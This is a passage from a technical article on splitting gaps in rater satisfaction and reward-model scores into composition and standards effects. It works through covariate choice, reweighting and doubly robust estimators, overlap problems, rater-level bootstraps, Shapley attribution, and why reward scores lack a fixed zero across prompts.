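| Expertise | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Expertise and difficulty | 0.11 | 0.04 |

An analyst who knew only the raters' expertise would report that they had become nine points harder to please. The true figure is four points, and the other five come from the harder prompts.

There is a formula for the amount that moves. If the analyst already has covariates $x$ and adds a feature $z$, the composition effect at A's standards grows by the following amount and the standards effect shrinks by the same amount:

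$$\sum_x p_B(x) \sum_z \left[p_A(z \mid x) - p_B(z \mid x)\right] s_A(x, z)$$

Among novices, the share of hard prompts rose from 20% to 40%, which lowers satisfaction by four points at last year's satisfaction rates. Among experts, it rose from 60% to 80%, which lowers satisfaction by six points. Each type of rater supplies half of this year's ratings, so counting prompt difficulty as composition attributes five more points of the overall decline to composition.

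The amount is zero if $z$ has the same distribution in both groups among items that match on $x$ (ignorability), or if $z$ does not affect the scores. It can also be negative. If this year's prompts had been easier than last year's, recording difficulty would have made the standards effect larger.

Two measures of what seems to be the same feature can give very different results. Equalizing years of schooling would remove 27% of the wage gap that Jackson and VanderWeele analysed, while equalizing test scores would remove 66%, although both measure education. An analyst who used prompt length as a proxy for difficulty could have the same problem.

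### Prompts, answers and raters

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe preference data in terms of causal inference. They separate features that depend only on the prompt, such as topic or task type, from features of the answer, such as length, style or whether it follows the instructions.

Prompt features affect votes and ratings differently. A vote depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a hard prompt can make both answers unsatisfactory without changing which one wins. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt feature rarely shifts both scores equally. A good summary is more concise than a good story, for example, so the type of task changes how much conciseness is worth. An analysis of win rates therefore needs the combination of task and answer features, and an analysis of satisfaction also needs the difficulty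 of the prompt by itself.

Reward models also learn only from differences in scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the fit to the votes unchanged. If a reward model gives coding answers a higher average score than advice answers, the difference may therefore be an arbitrary offset. A composition effect that uses those scores to value a change in the mix of prompts would include that offset.

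Whether an answer feature should count as composition depends on what the analyst wants to know. Suppose Hindi speakers are less satisfied with an assistant than English speakers, and the assistant makes more factual errors in Hindi. Errors should count as composition if the analyst wants to know whether Hindi speakers judge the same answers more harshly. But if the analyst wants to know how well the assistant serves Hindi speakers, the errors are part of the finding, and reporting only the gap that remains after adjusting for them would be misleading.

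Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, treats the choice of features as a value judgement that analysts should make openly. He calls a covariate "allowable" if differences in it count as a fair reason for a difference in outcomes. His example is the gap in blood-pressure control between black and white patients. Reports on such gaps usually adjust for age and sex. A doctor deciding whether to intensify treatment may also consider diabetes and current blood pressure, but should ignore education and insurance. An analyst may still need data on education and insurance to estimate the effect of treatment without bias. Jackson's formulas can use both for this purpose without including them in the definition of the gap.

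Answer features can also break overlap. If last year's assistant never refused a request, last year's raters had no refusals to score, so their data provide no estimate of how they would have scored this year's refusals.

Features that usually occur together cause a less visible problem. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on simulated votes that depended on both features, and varied the correlation between them. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new answers from the same distribution, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on answers where the two features were negatively correlated. A scoring rule can therefore seem accurate on one group's items but poorly predict how that group would score the other group's items.

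For raters, the candidates include age, expertise and experience with AI. The feature that defines the groups can't be one of them. If age defines the groups, for example, no rater under 35 can be matched on age with a rater over 55. Expertise is harder to classify, because experts in the company's survey gave lower ratings than novices even on prompts of the same difficulty. Counting expertise as composition puts this gap into the composition effect, although it is a difference in how people judge. On prompts of equal difficulty, raters of the same type became stricter by four points, and the pool as a whole became stricter by more than that.

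### Features that follow from group membership

In studies of pay, some of the usual covariates are themselves affected by group membership. A woman's occupation may reflect discrimination, so comparing men and women in the same occupation leaves that discrimination out of the unexplained part of the pay gap. Huber (2015), in *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps*, shows that conventional decompositions implicitly assume a simple mediation model, in which group membership affects the outcome partly through intermediate variables. He thinks this model is probably too simple, so the components may have no causal meaning.

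Prompts are in a similar position when raters write their own. Age may affect what people ask, which in turn affects how satisfied they are. Other traits can affect both the prompts and the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely to ask about niche topics and to like the detailed, jargon-filled answers that such questions produce. If nobody records expertise, technical answers may score highly because the raters who asked for them were experts.

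Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version of this problem using a dataset with two sets of prompts. Labellers had judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Other researchers later added synthetic labels so that every pair of answers had both judgements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models while varying how closely the labeller's objective matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, every model's accuracy on the swapped cases, such as helpfulness judgements on harmful prompts, was just under 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the match weakened. A counterfactual average depends on this kind of prediction because it applies one group's standards to the other group's items.

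Prompts can also depend on the system they are written for. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to different versions of an image generator and asked them to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. The analysis covers 1,893 participants. Images from the newer DALL-E 3 were closer to the target than those from DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on an automatic measure of similarity. The researchers then ran the prompts written for each of these two versions on the other.

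With the old prompts, the new model scored 0.0084 higher than the old one on a measure of similarity between images, not of anyone's preference. Prompts written for the new model raised its score by a further 0.0079. On the old model, these newer prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the old ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The composition effect is therefore 0.0079 with the new model as the reference and 0.0020 with the old one. Unlike surveys of raters, the experiment assigned people to models at random, so the difference in prompts is itself an effect of the model. Treating prompts as composition, with the new model as the reference, attributes only about half of the improvement to the new model, although the upgrade caused all of it.

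Participants using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the difference widened over successive attempts as they saw what the model could do. Users of a chat assistant probably also adapt their messages to the model's responses. For example, a user who gets a vague first answer may write a long clarification. If the analyst counts the length of all the user's messages as composition, the composition effect will include part of the harm done by the vague answer.

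Jackson requires that the variable an intervention targets not affect the allowable covariates, which holds if researchers measure them no later than the moment of the intervention. In conversations, the opening prompt and traits recorded in advance fit this rule best. The assistant can still influence an opening prompt, because a returning user has learnt from earlier sessions what the assistant does well.

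### Causal and descriptive readings

A composition effect is often read as the amount by which a gap would shrink if someone equalized the covariates. Jackson and VanderWeele show that this reading is incomplete until the analyst specifies which covariates would change and which would stay as they are. They compare four interventions on the wage gap, and each has a counterpart for raters:

| Intervention on the wage gap | Share removed | Counterpart for raters |
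|---|---|---|
| Equalize childhood circumstances | 26% | Equalize expertise |
| Equalize test scores among men with the same childhood circumstances | 65% | Equalize prompts among raters with the same expertise |
| Equalize both | 74% | Equalize both |
| Equalize test scores only | 66% | Equalize prompts, whatever the raters' expertise |

The 66% is a share of the full gap in log wages, which is 0.41, while the 65% is a share of the 0.30 gap among men with the same childhood circumstances. The second intervention would not remove any difference in test scores that comes from growing up poor.

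The company's survey shows how far such figures can differ. If the company gave all of this year's raters last year's overall mix of prompts, 30% of them hard, regardless of expertise, satisfaction would rise from 65% to 73.5% at this year's rates. This 8.5-point gain exceeds the five points reattributed when difficulty was counted as composition along with expertise, because experts would no longer receive harder prompts than novices.

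This forecast holds only if, among raters with the same group and recorded traits, nothing unrecorded influences both the prompts they write and the scores they give. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's medical experts would violate this condition if the company hadn't recorded their expertise. Assigning prompts at random would satisfy it. Experts might still score the same answers differently from novices, but that would be a real difference in judgement and would not bias the comparison of prompts.

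Jackson and VanderWeele also require that the traits that confound prompts and scores not result from group membership or from earlier values of the covariates being changed. In a comparison of age groups, experience with AI could violate this condition if younger people have more of it because of their age and it affects both what they ask and how they score. In such cases, Jackson and VanderWeele advise against the ordinary Oaxaca-Blinder formulas and supply more general ones. Their intervention changes only the covariates, so a comparison of age groups does not require imagining a rater at a different age.

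A descriptive reading needs only overlap and enough data to estimate the rates. An analyst can then say that applying last year's rates to this year's mix of raters and prompts would give 69% satisfaction. This is a fair way to compare two surveys, and it helps a team decide what to investigate. The analyst can also include covariates that follow from group membership, as long as they state that the comparison holds them fixed. A descriptive reading doesn't support forecasting the effect of a new mix of prompts, or claiming that the standards effect measures a difference in taste. Didden, who studies the gender pay gap in western Germany, observes that analysts often interpret the components causally without explicitly justifying the strong assumptions this requires.

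### Splitting the gap in layers

A single composition effect combines a change in who is rating with a change in what they ask. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates changes of this kind. It decomposes the difference in an algorithm's accuracy between two settings, so its outcome is a measure of error, but the same algebra applies when the outcome is whether a rater is satisfied.

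They divide the covariates into baseline features $w$, such as a patient's age and sex, and conditional features $z$, such as diagnoses, whose distribution may depend on the baseline. For raters, $w$ can be expertise and $z$ the difficulty of the prompt. The method replaces one distribution at a time, starting with the baseline features. If $s_A(w)$ is last year's average score for raters of type $w$, the gap becomes

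$$\begin{aligned} \bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = {} & \underbrace{\sum_w \left[p_A(w) - p_B(w)\right] s_A(w)}_{\text{rater traits: } 0.06} \\ & + \underbrace{\sum_w p_B(w) \sum_z \left[p_A(z \mid w) - p_B(z \mid w)\right] s_A(w,z)}_{\text{prompts, given traits: } 0.05} \\ & + \underbrace{\sum_{w,z} p_B(w,z)\left[s_A(w,z) - s_B(w,z)\right]}_{\text{scores, given both: } 0.04} \end{aligned}$$

The first two terms add up to the composition effect of 0.11, and the third is the standards effect. The middle term is the amount that moved from the standards effect to the composition effect when the analyst counted difficulty, as well as expertise, as composition.

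The order in which covariates are added changes how much of the gap is attributed to each. Difficulty accounts for 0.086 of the gap when it is the only covariate but 0.05 when expertise is added first. The difference is attributed to expertise because experts ask harder questions than novices, so recruiting more experts makes the prompts harder. Putting expertise first makes sense if it shapes what people ask. Feng and colleagues don't require a full causal map of the features, but the analyst still has to decide which ones belong in the baseline.

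The two case studies show how the layers can identify different problems. A model that predicted hospital readmissions was 70% accurate for patients in general and 53% accurate for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the covariates, with the largest estimated contributions from diagnoses related to drugs and substance use. A model that predicted whether people had public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska and 66% in Louisiana. Most of that drop came from the outcome term, meaning that people with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance in the two states.

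Income contributed most to that outcome difference, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain why. If so, adjusting income for local prices might have moved part of the difference into the covariates. Feng and colleagues list omitted variables, measurement error and different definitions of the outcome as possible causes of a large outcome term. The company's last four points could likewise come from an omitted variable, in this case worse answers this year. Adding a layer for answers, between prompts and scores, would help to check this.

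### Choosing and reporting covariates in stages

The layers suggest an order for adding covariates, from features that exist before the conversation to those that emerge during it:

1. Report the raw gap, with no covariates.
2. Add rater traits recorded before the raters used the assistant.
3. Add features of the opening prompt, such as topic, language and difficulty.
4. Add features of the answer, such as length, tone and refusal, if the question is whether the groups judge the same answers differently.

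Later turns need a separate analysis because they respond to the assistant's earlier answers. At each stage, the report should give both effects, calculated using each group's standards, and the share of items with no match in the other group. In their study of Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues also add controls for prompts in stages.

The analyst should fix the list of features before seeing the results. In the company's survey, the estimated standards effect can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.15 depending on which of the available covariates are included, so an analyst who chose the list afterwards could pick a convenient estimate. A large change between stages shows which layer to examine. If the effect hardly changes across the stages, that is mildly reassuring about similar unrecorded features, but it doesn't rule out an important feature of a different kind.

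Text makes the choice harder because almost every prompt is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often only one user scores a given prompt and its answers, so analysts have to reduce the text to a few features. Feng and colleagues suggest using interpretable concepts or low-dimensional embeddings (short lists of numbers that summarize a text). But if the features are detailed enough to capture spelling or dialect, they may reveal which group wrote each prompt, and then few items in one group will have a match in the other.

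The labels must also not depend on either group's judgements. If the company called a prompt "hard" whenever its rater was dissatisfied, stricter raters would appear to have written harder prompts, and their strictness would count as composition. To avoid this, the same independent labellers can rate difficulty for both years without seeing the satisfaction scores.

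## Estimating the average under the other group's standards

In the coding-and-advice example, four satisfaction rates were enough to calculate that B's prompts would average 0.74 under A's standards. Real prompts and answers differ in many more ways, and most combinations of features occur only once or twice, so an analyst has to estimate this average by modeling how A scores items, how the two mixes differ, or both.

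### Predicting, reweighting and combining

The regression estimator predicts how A would have scored each of B's items:

1. Fit a model $\hat{s}_A(x)$ that predicts a score from an item's features, using only A's ratings.
2. Predict a score for each of B's $n_B$ items.
3. Average the predictions:

$$\hat{Y}^{\text{reg}}_{B|A} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} \hat{s}_A(x_i)$$

The two effects then follow by subtraction, as before. Equation 3 in Quintero and colleagues (2026) contains a slip. Its last term is the average of group H, the reference group, but should be the average of group K. With the equation as printed, the two effects always sum to zero (−0.08 and +0.08 in the example) instead of to the gap.

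The model can be a linear regression or something more flexible, although flexible models produced more sign flips in the hospital data.

The reweighting estimator uses A's actual scores and reweights A's items to resemble B's. RDocumentation's entry on an R decomposition package credits this approach to DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux, who published it in a 1996 study of American wages.

1. Pool both groups' items and train a classifier to estimate $\hat{e}(x)$, the probability that an item with features $x$ comes from B.
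2. Give each of A's items a weight that estimates $p_B(x)/p_A(x)$:

$$\hat{\omega}(x) = \frac{\hat{e}(x)}{1-\hat{e}(x)} \cdot \frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

3. Average A's scores with these weights:

$$\hat{Y}^{\text{rew}}_{B|A} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \hat{\omega}(x_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \hat{\omega}(x_i)}$$

In the example, each of A's coding ratings gets a weight of 3/7 and each of its advice ratings gets a weight of 7/3, so the weighted average is again 0.74. The same weights work for any other summary of the scores, such as the share of answers that received one star out of five. The lecture slides *Decompositions* divide by the sum of the weights, which keeps the result within the range of the scores.

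The third estimator combines the two, so that one of the models can be wrong:

1. Fit the regression $\hat{s}_A(x)$ and the weights $\hat{\omega}(x)$ as above.
2. Average the regression's predictions over B's items.
3. Calculate the regression's error on each of A's items, average the errors with the weights, and add the result:

$$\hat{Y}^{\text{comb}}_{B|A} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B}\hat{s}_A(x_i) + \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\hat{\omega}(x_i)\left[Y_i - \hat{s}_A(x_i)\right]$$

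Suppose the regression leaves out prompt type and predicts 0.66 for everything. Its average over B's prompts is then 0.66, which is eight points too low. A's ratings average 0.06 below this prediction for coding and 0.14 above it for advice. With the correct weights, these errors add $0.3 \times (-0.06) + 0.7 \times 0.14 = 0.08$ and bring the estimate to 0.74. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each type of prompt, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. If both are wrong, because the regression leaves out prompt type and every weight is 1, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.66.

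In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) tested the combined estimator on 1,000 simulated datasets. When they left the quadratic terms out of only one of the two models, the regression or the classifier, it did as well as the method that used only the correct model. When they left the terms out of both, its errors were significantly larger than with correct models.

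The combined estimator also works well with machine-learning models, because its bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors. Two mediocre models can therefore give a fairly good estimate. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues recommend fitting the models on different data from those used for the final averages. Cross-fitting does this by splitting the data into several parts and, for each part, using models trained on the others.

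The right estimator also depends on the reference standards. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, show that the combined estimator needs a separate regression for each group if the reference is A's standards, B's standards or a fixed average of them. If the reference is the pooled standards, it needs a single regression on all the ratings. In their simulations, using the wrong regression setup for the reference produced confidence intervals that missed the true value too often. More data did not help, because the intervals narrowed faster than the bias shrank.

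### Prompts that only one group writes

Suppose a tenth of B's prompts are about pensions, a subject nobody in A asks about. B's mix is now 30% coding, 60% advice and 10% pensions, and B's raters are satisfied with 40% of the pension answers. B's average is 0.61, so the gap is 0.05. The counterfactual average is

$$0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times s_A(\text{pensions}) = 0.66 + 0.1 \times s_A(\text{pensions})$$

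A's ratings contain no information about the last term. Every method that still returns a number has filled it in somehow:

| Treatment of pension prompts | A's implied satisfaction with them | Composition effect | Standards effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression that records only "coding" or "not coding" | 80% | −0.080 | +0.130 |
| Reweighting A's items | 73% | −0.073 | +0.123 |
| Assuming that both groups would score them alike | 40% | −0.040 | +0.090 |
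| Lowest possible value | 0% | 0 | +0.050 |
| Highest possible value | 100% | −0.100 | +0.150 |

The regression treats pensions as advice. Reweighting can only use A's coding and advice ratings, so it implicitly gives pensions the weighted average of those ratings. The last two rows show that the standards effect lies between 5 and 15 points without any assumption about pensions. Such bounds require a score with a minimum and a maximum, which a satisfaction rate has and a reward model's score usually doesn't.

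Many analysts drop unmatched items, which economists call trimming. Flachaire and Picard point out that this means either assuming no difference in standards for those items or changing the population under study. *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports* (2024), which studies racial gaps in wealth, instead gives the unmatched observations a separate term. When this method is applied to the averages here, the composition effect on coding and advice is −0.073 and the standards effect is +0.100. B's pension prompts account for the remaining +0.023, because B's raters are less satisfied with pension answers (40%) than with B's other answers (63%).

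Overlap is needed in only one direction at a time. When A's standards are the reference, A must have rated every kind of item that B rated, but A may also have rated kinds that B did not. The requirement is reversed when B's standards are the reference, so it may be possible to estimate one of the two splits but not the other.

A few matching items are only slightly better than none. If 5 of A's 1,000 ratings were about pensions, each would get a weight of 20, and together they would make up a tenth of the counterfactual average. A single changed vote would move the estimate by two points. Large datasets can have the same problem, because analysts tend to record more features when they have more data. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees by Strittmatter and Wunsch, in which 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man once the researchers matched on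 the ten variables that best explained men's wages.

Pooled standards avoid large weights. When only B has a kind of item, the pooled standard for it is B's own, so no extrapolation is needed. But those items also add nothing to the standards effect. Flachaire and Picard therefore warn against including features that are related to group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. For example, in a comparison of British and American raters, including the spelling of "colour" as a feature would separate the groups almost perfectly and push the standards effect towards zero.

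The shared mix of Cai and colleagues also avoids large weights. If the groups are the same size, each item's weight is proportional to its probability of coming from the other group. That probability can't exceed 1, so no single item can dominate the average. The pension prompts get a weight of zero.

### Binary votes, ties and repeat raters

Satisfaction is often recorded as yes or no. Quintero and colleagues note that health and policy researchers commonly fit ordinary linear regressions to such outcomes. This is harmless when every combination of categories has its own term, but with a continuous feature the regression can predict impossible rates. If satisfaction falls from 90% for answers of 100 words to 50% for answers of 500, a straight line predicts −10% at 1,100 words. A logistic regression keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The analyst should average its predicted probabilities,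 not the underlying log-odds, because the gap is a difference between average probabilities.

For a vote between two answers, the item is the pair, and an average makes sense only if every vote is scored from the same side. An analyst studying a new model could record 1 when its answer wins, 0 when it loses and ½ for a tie. This coding hides some differences in standards, because a group that always votes for a tie and a group that splits evenly between the two answers both average ½. Decomposing the shares of wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" votes separately is safer. If the analyst uses the same normalized weights for all four, the four composition effects sum to zero, and so do the four standards effects, because the shares always sum to one.

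Raters who vote many times raise two further problems. One is deciding whose standards the average should represent. If a tenth of the raters cast half of the votes, their standards get half of the weight in the average, unless the analyst weights each vote by one over the number of votes its rater cast. Weighting votes equally and weighting raters equally are both reasonable, but they estimate different averages.

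The other problem is that the standard errors of Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assume independent observations, and ratings by the same person are not independent. Suppose 200 raters each judge 50 answers, and the correlation between two ratings by the same rater is 0.1. The variance of the average is then $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$ times what it would be with independent ratings. The 10,000 ratings carry about as much information as 1,700 ratings from different people, and the standard error of a 66% satisfaction rate rises from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

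A bootstrap that resamples raters instead of votes takes this into account:

1. Draw raters at random, with replacement, until each group has as many as before.
2. Include all the votes of each rater drawn, as many times as that rater was drawn.
3. Refit the models and recalculate both effects.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

If the same people voted in both years, the analyst should resample people so that each draw includes a person's votes from both years. With cross-fitting, all of a rater's votes, including copies created by resampling, should be in the same part of the data. Otherwise the model can learn a rater's habits from some votes and appear to predict the rest well. Prompts scored by many people also create dependence between votes and may need resampling too.

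Refitting a large model 1,000 times takes a lot of computation. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap, which fits the models once and then randomly reweights each observation's contribution to the estimate in each repetition. Giving all of a rater's votes the same random weight within a repetition would adapt this method to raters who vote more than once. Neither bootstrap accounts for uncertainty from a missing feature or from a kind of prompt that one group never wrote.

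### Credit for single features

A product team usually wants to know which features account for a composition effect. In a linear regression, each feature's share is its difference in averages multiplied by its slope. For categories, the omitted-group problem arises again because the shares depend on the baseline. If advice is the baseline, the whole effect is attributed to coding, as $(0.7 - 0.3) \times (0.60 - 0.80) = -0.08$. If coding is the baseline, the same effect is attributed to advice, as $(0.3 - 0.7) \times (0.80 - 0.60) = -0.08$. The total for "type of prompt" is the same either way, so the team should report that total and not the shares of individual categories.

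Even a continuous feature has this problem, because its share of the standards effect depends on where its scale starts. Suppose each extra 100 words changes A's scores by two points less than B's, and B's answers average 300 words. Length then contributes −6 points to the standards effect if it is measured from zero words. Measuring it from 300 words instead moves those −6 points to the difference in intercepts, so length contributes nothing.

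Shapley values can also remove the dependence on order seen in the company's survey, where prompt difficulty accounted for 8.6 points of the decline when considered first but 5 points when considered after expertise. Averaging over the two orders attributes 6.8 points to difficulty and 4.2 to expertise.

These figures still depend on which changes the analyst averages over. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues start from a causal ordering of the variables. Each step changes either the distribution of one variable given its causes or the rule that produces the outcome. If expertise affects which prompts people write, the analyst changes the share of experts, the difficulty of the prompts that each type of rater writes, and the scoring standards. Averaging over the six possible orders credits 6.25 points to the change in raters, 4.75 to the change in their prompts and 4 to standards. The data are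 the same, but expertise now gets more credit than difficulty because this version counts the harder prompts that new experts write as part of the change in raters.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues applied this version to the hourly wages of about 32,500 Americans. Women had slightly more education than men, which narrowed the pay gap, but the occupations they held at a given level of education widened it by slightly more. Most of the gap came from women being paid less than men with the same education and occupation. Computing Shapley values for ten features requires up to 2,048 averages, nearly all of them counterfactual. Using a single causal order requires only about ten averages, but doesn't show whether the results depend on the order chosen.

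### Differences in standards that do not exist

Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that two popular tools for explaining flexible machine-learning models can indicate a difference in standards between groups whose standards are identical. This matters here because such tools seem a natural replacement for the slopes of a linear regression.

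Functional ANOVA splits a model's prediction into a constant plus a term for each feature and each combination of features, with every term centred to average zero over the data. Suppose both groups give an answer 4 points plus 2 for each worked example it contains. Group A's answers have one example on average and group B's have three, so the average scores are 6 and 10, and the gap is entirely a composition effect.

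1. Functional ANOVA on A's data gives a constant of 6 and a term $2(x - 1)$ for the number of examples $x$.
2. On B's data, it gives a constant of 10 and a term $2(x - 3)$. Both sums equal $4 + 2x$.
3. To compare standards, the analyst evaluates both terms on A's answers. A's term averages 0 and B's averages $2 \times (1 - 3) = -4$.
4. The analyst concludes that B's raters value examples four points less than A's do, and that B's raters are four points more generous in general.

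The two false differences cancel, so the total standards effect is correctly zero, and only the credit assigned to features is wrong. An ordinary regression can go wrong in a similar way if the analyst centres each group's features on that group's own averages, because the intercepts then differ by four points.

The other tool, accumulated local effects, measures how the prediction changes with small changes in one feature, averages those changes over the other features, and adds up the averages. In the example from Quintero and colleagues, both groups' scores are the product of two features. The second feature averages zero in one group and $\mu$ in the other, so the first feature appears to raise scores only in the group where the second averages $\mu$.

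These cases are not rare, because when a score is a sum of separate functions of independent features, functional ANOVA avoids false differences only if each function has the same average in both groups. For any two different mixes, functional ANOVA produces a false difference under some scoring rule.

The remedy is to explain both groups' models with a method whose terms don't depend on either group's mix. For features with countably many values, and under smoothness conditions, Quintero and colleagues prove that this independence is necessary and sufficient. For continuous features, they prove it is sufficient and conjecture that it is necessary. The original version of functional ANOVA meets the condition by averaging over a uniform distribution. If that distribution's midpoint were two examples, both groups would get a constant of 8 and a term $2(x - 2)$, and the false difference would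 disappear.

A uniform distribution also includes combinations of features that nobody has rated, where a flexible model's predictions may be meaningless. Researchers made functional ANOVA depend on the data to avoid this problem. To compare two groups, an analyst could instead centre both sets of terms on the pooled items. Identical scoring rules would then get identical terms, and the average would cover only items that someone has rated.

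### Attributing a model's loss of accuracy

Several methods related to those of Cai and colleagues and of Feng and colleagues also explain a model's loss of accuracy. Such methods could help explain why a reward model agrees less often with this year's human votes than with last year's. The outcome would then be the model's agreement with the voter rather than its score.

In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2023, first released in 2022), an early example, Zhang, Singh and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the change in accuracy among the distributions that had shifted. They estimated accuracy under each combination of old and new distributions by reweighting the data using classifiers. The method requires a known causal graph with every variable observed. They justify this requirement with a case in which a model predicts $Y$ from $X$ and the averages of both rise. The model's error grows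 by the same amount whether the change began in $X$ and affected $Y$ or began in $Y$ and affected $X$, so the increase alone can't show where the change began.

An average can also hide which group is harmed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The difference is small, but the model may do far worse for one group of patients. The paper's framework, SHIFT, replaces estimates with yes-or-no tests, which need less data, and does not require a causal graph.

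The user first chooses the smallest subgroup size and the smallest loss of performance that matter. SHIFT then runs two tests on subgroups of at least that size. The first checks whether any subgroup lost more than the chosen amount because the mix changed, and the second checks whether any did because outcomes changed for the same features. In the coding-and-advice example, going from A's standards to B's lowers satisfaction by 20 points on advice and raises it by 10 on coding. With a tolerance of five points and enough data, the second test should detect the drop on advice, even on A's mix of prompts, where the average standards effect is only −0.01.

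If a test finds an affected subgroup, SHIFT checks whether a change in only a few features could explain the loss. The null hypothesis is that the proposed explanation is adequate, and SHIFT flags every explanation the test does not reject. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which of these is the true cause. With little data, the test seldom rejects anything, so a long list of possible explanations may only mean that the sample was small.

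## When two groups or models do not share a scale

The decomposition subtracts one side's scores from the other's, which makes sense only if a given score means the same thing on both sides. Two reward-model checkpoints can agree on every preference and still have different average scores. Two groups of raters can have the same tastes but different win rates, or give the same rating to answers they like to different degrees. None of the estimators described so far detects these problems, because they all take the scores as given.

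### Why a reward score has no fixed zero

The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$. The chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three quarters of the time. Lambert explains that it is common to write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, which turns ratios of strengths into differences between scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes two uses of Bradley–Terry with language models. On a leaderboard, the items are the language models, and each has one score. In reward learning, the items are answers to prompts, and the reward model learns a function $r(x, y)$ that scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

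Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's point that votes leave each prompt's overall score level undetermined follows from one line of algebra. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so any constant $C(x)$ added to both scores cancels:

$$\left[r(x,y_1) + C(x)\right] - \left[r(x,y_2) + C(x)\right] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

A leaderboard has one undetermined constant for the whole table, whereas a reward model has one for every prompt.

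Suppose an old and a new checkpoint score the same answers, along with a fixed reference answer to each prompt.

| Prompt | Answer, old | Reference, old | Answer, new | Reference, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Advice | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both checkpoints score the coding answer 1 point above its reference and the advice answer half a point below its reference. The new checkpoint adds 3 points to coding scores and subtracts 1 from advice scores. The answers' average reward therefore rises from 1.75 to 2.75 if half of the test prompts are about coding, but falls from 1.55 to 0.95 if only a tenth are. Because the items are identical, the decomposition attributes the whole change to standards, even though the checkpoints have the same preferences.

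When the mixes differ, the constants change both effects. At A's standards, the amounts are

$$\underbrace{\sum_x \left[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\right] C_A(x)}_{\text{added to composition}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_x p_B(x)\left[C_A(x) - C_B(x)\right]}_{\text{added to standards}}$$

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. Data are sufficient for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit them equally well give the same result for that purpose. Votes between answers to the same prompt are therefore sufficient for choosing the best answer to that prompt, but not for averaging rewards over prompts. The paper's results for multi-step tasks also suggest a remedy, because comparisons between different starting points leave only one constant undetermined,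 and it is the same for all of them. Votes between answers to different prompts would likewise leave a reward model with a single undetermined constant shared by all prompts, and absolute votes would also provide information about the overall level.

### Whether the offsets carry information

A trained network still has to produce some offset for each prompt, and that offset may reflect something it has learnt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this with six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of answers that each model scored highest across all prompts had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

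The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which removes the prompt's offset. This preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The offsets had therefore helped to find prompts with better answers, even in the three models trained on pairwise preferences, whose training does not constrain them.

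However, the offsets also include much variation that is absent from human ratings. In HelpSteer2, another set of rated answers, human ratings hardly vary between prompts, yet differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. A gap in average reward could come from this variation or from variation that also appears in human ratings.

Training on ratings can constrain the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. In the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model, the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points. Shuffling the average ratings across prompts removed the benefit. The model without the term was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), so high accuracy on a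 standard preference benchmark doesn't show that a model's scores are comparable across prompts.

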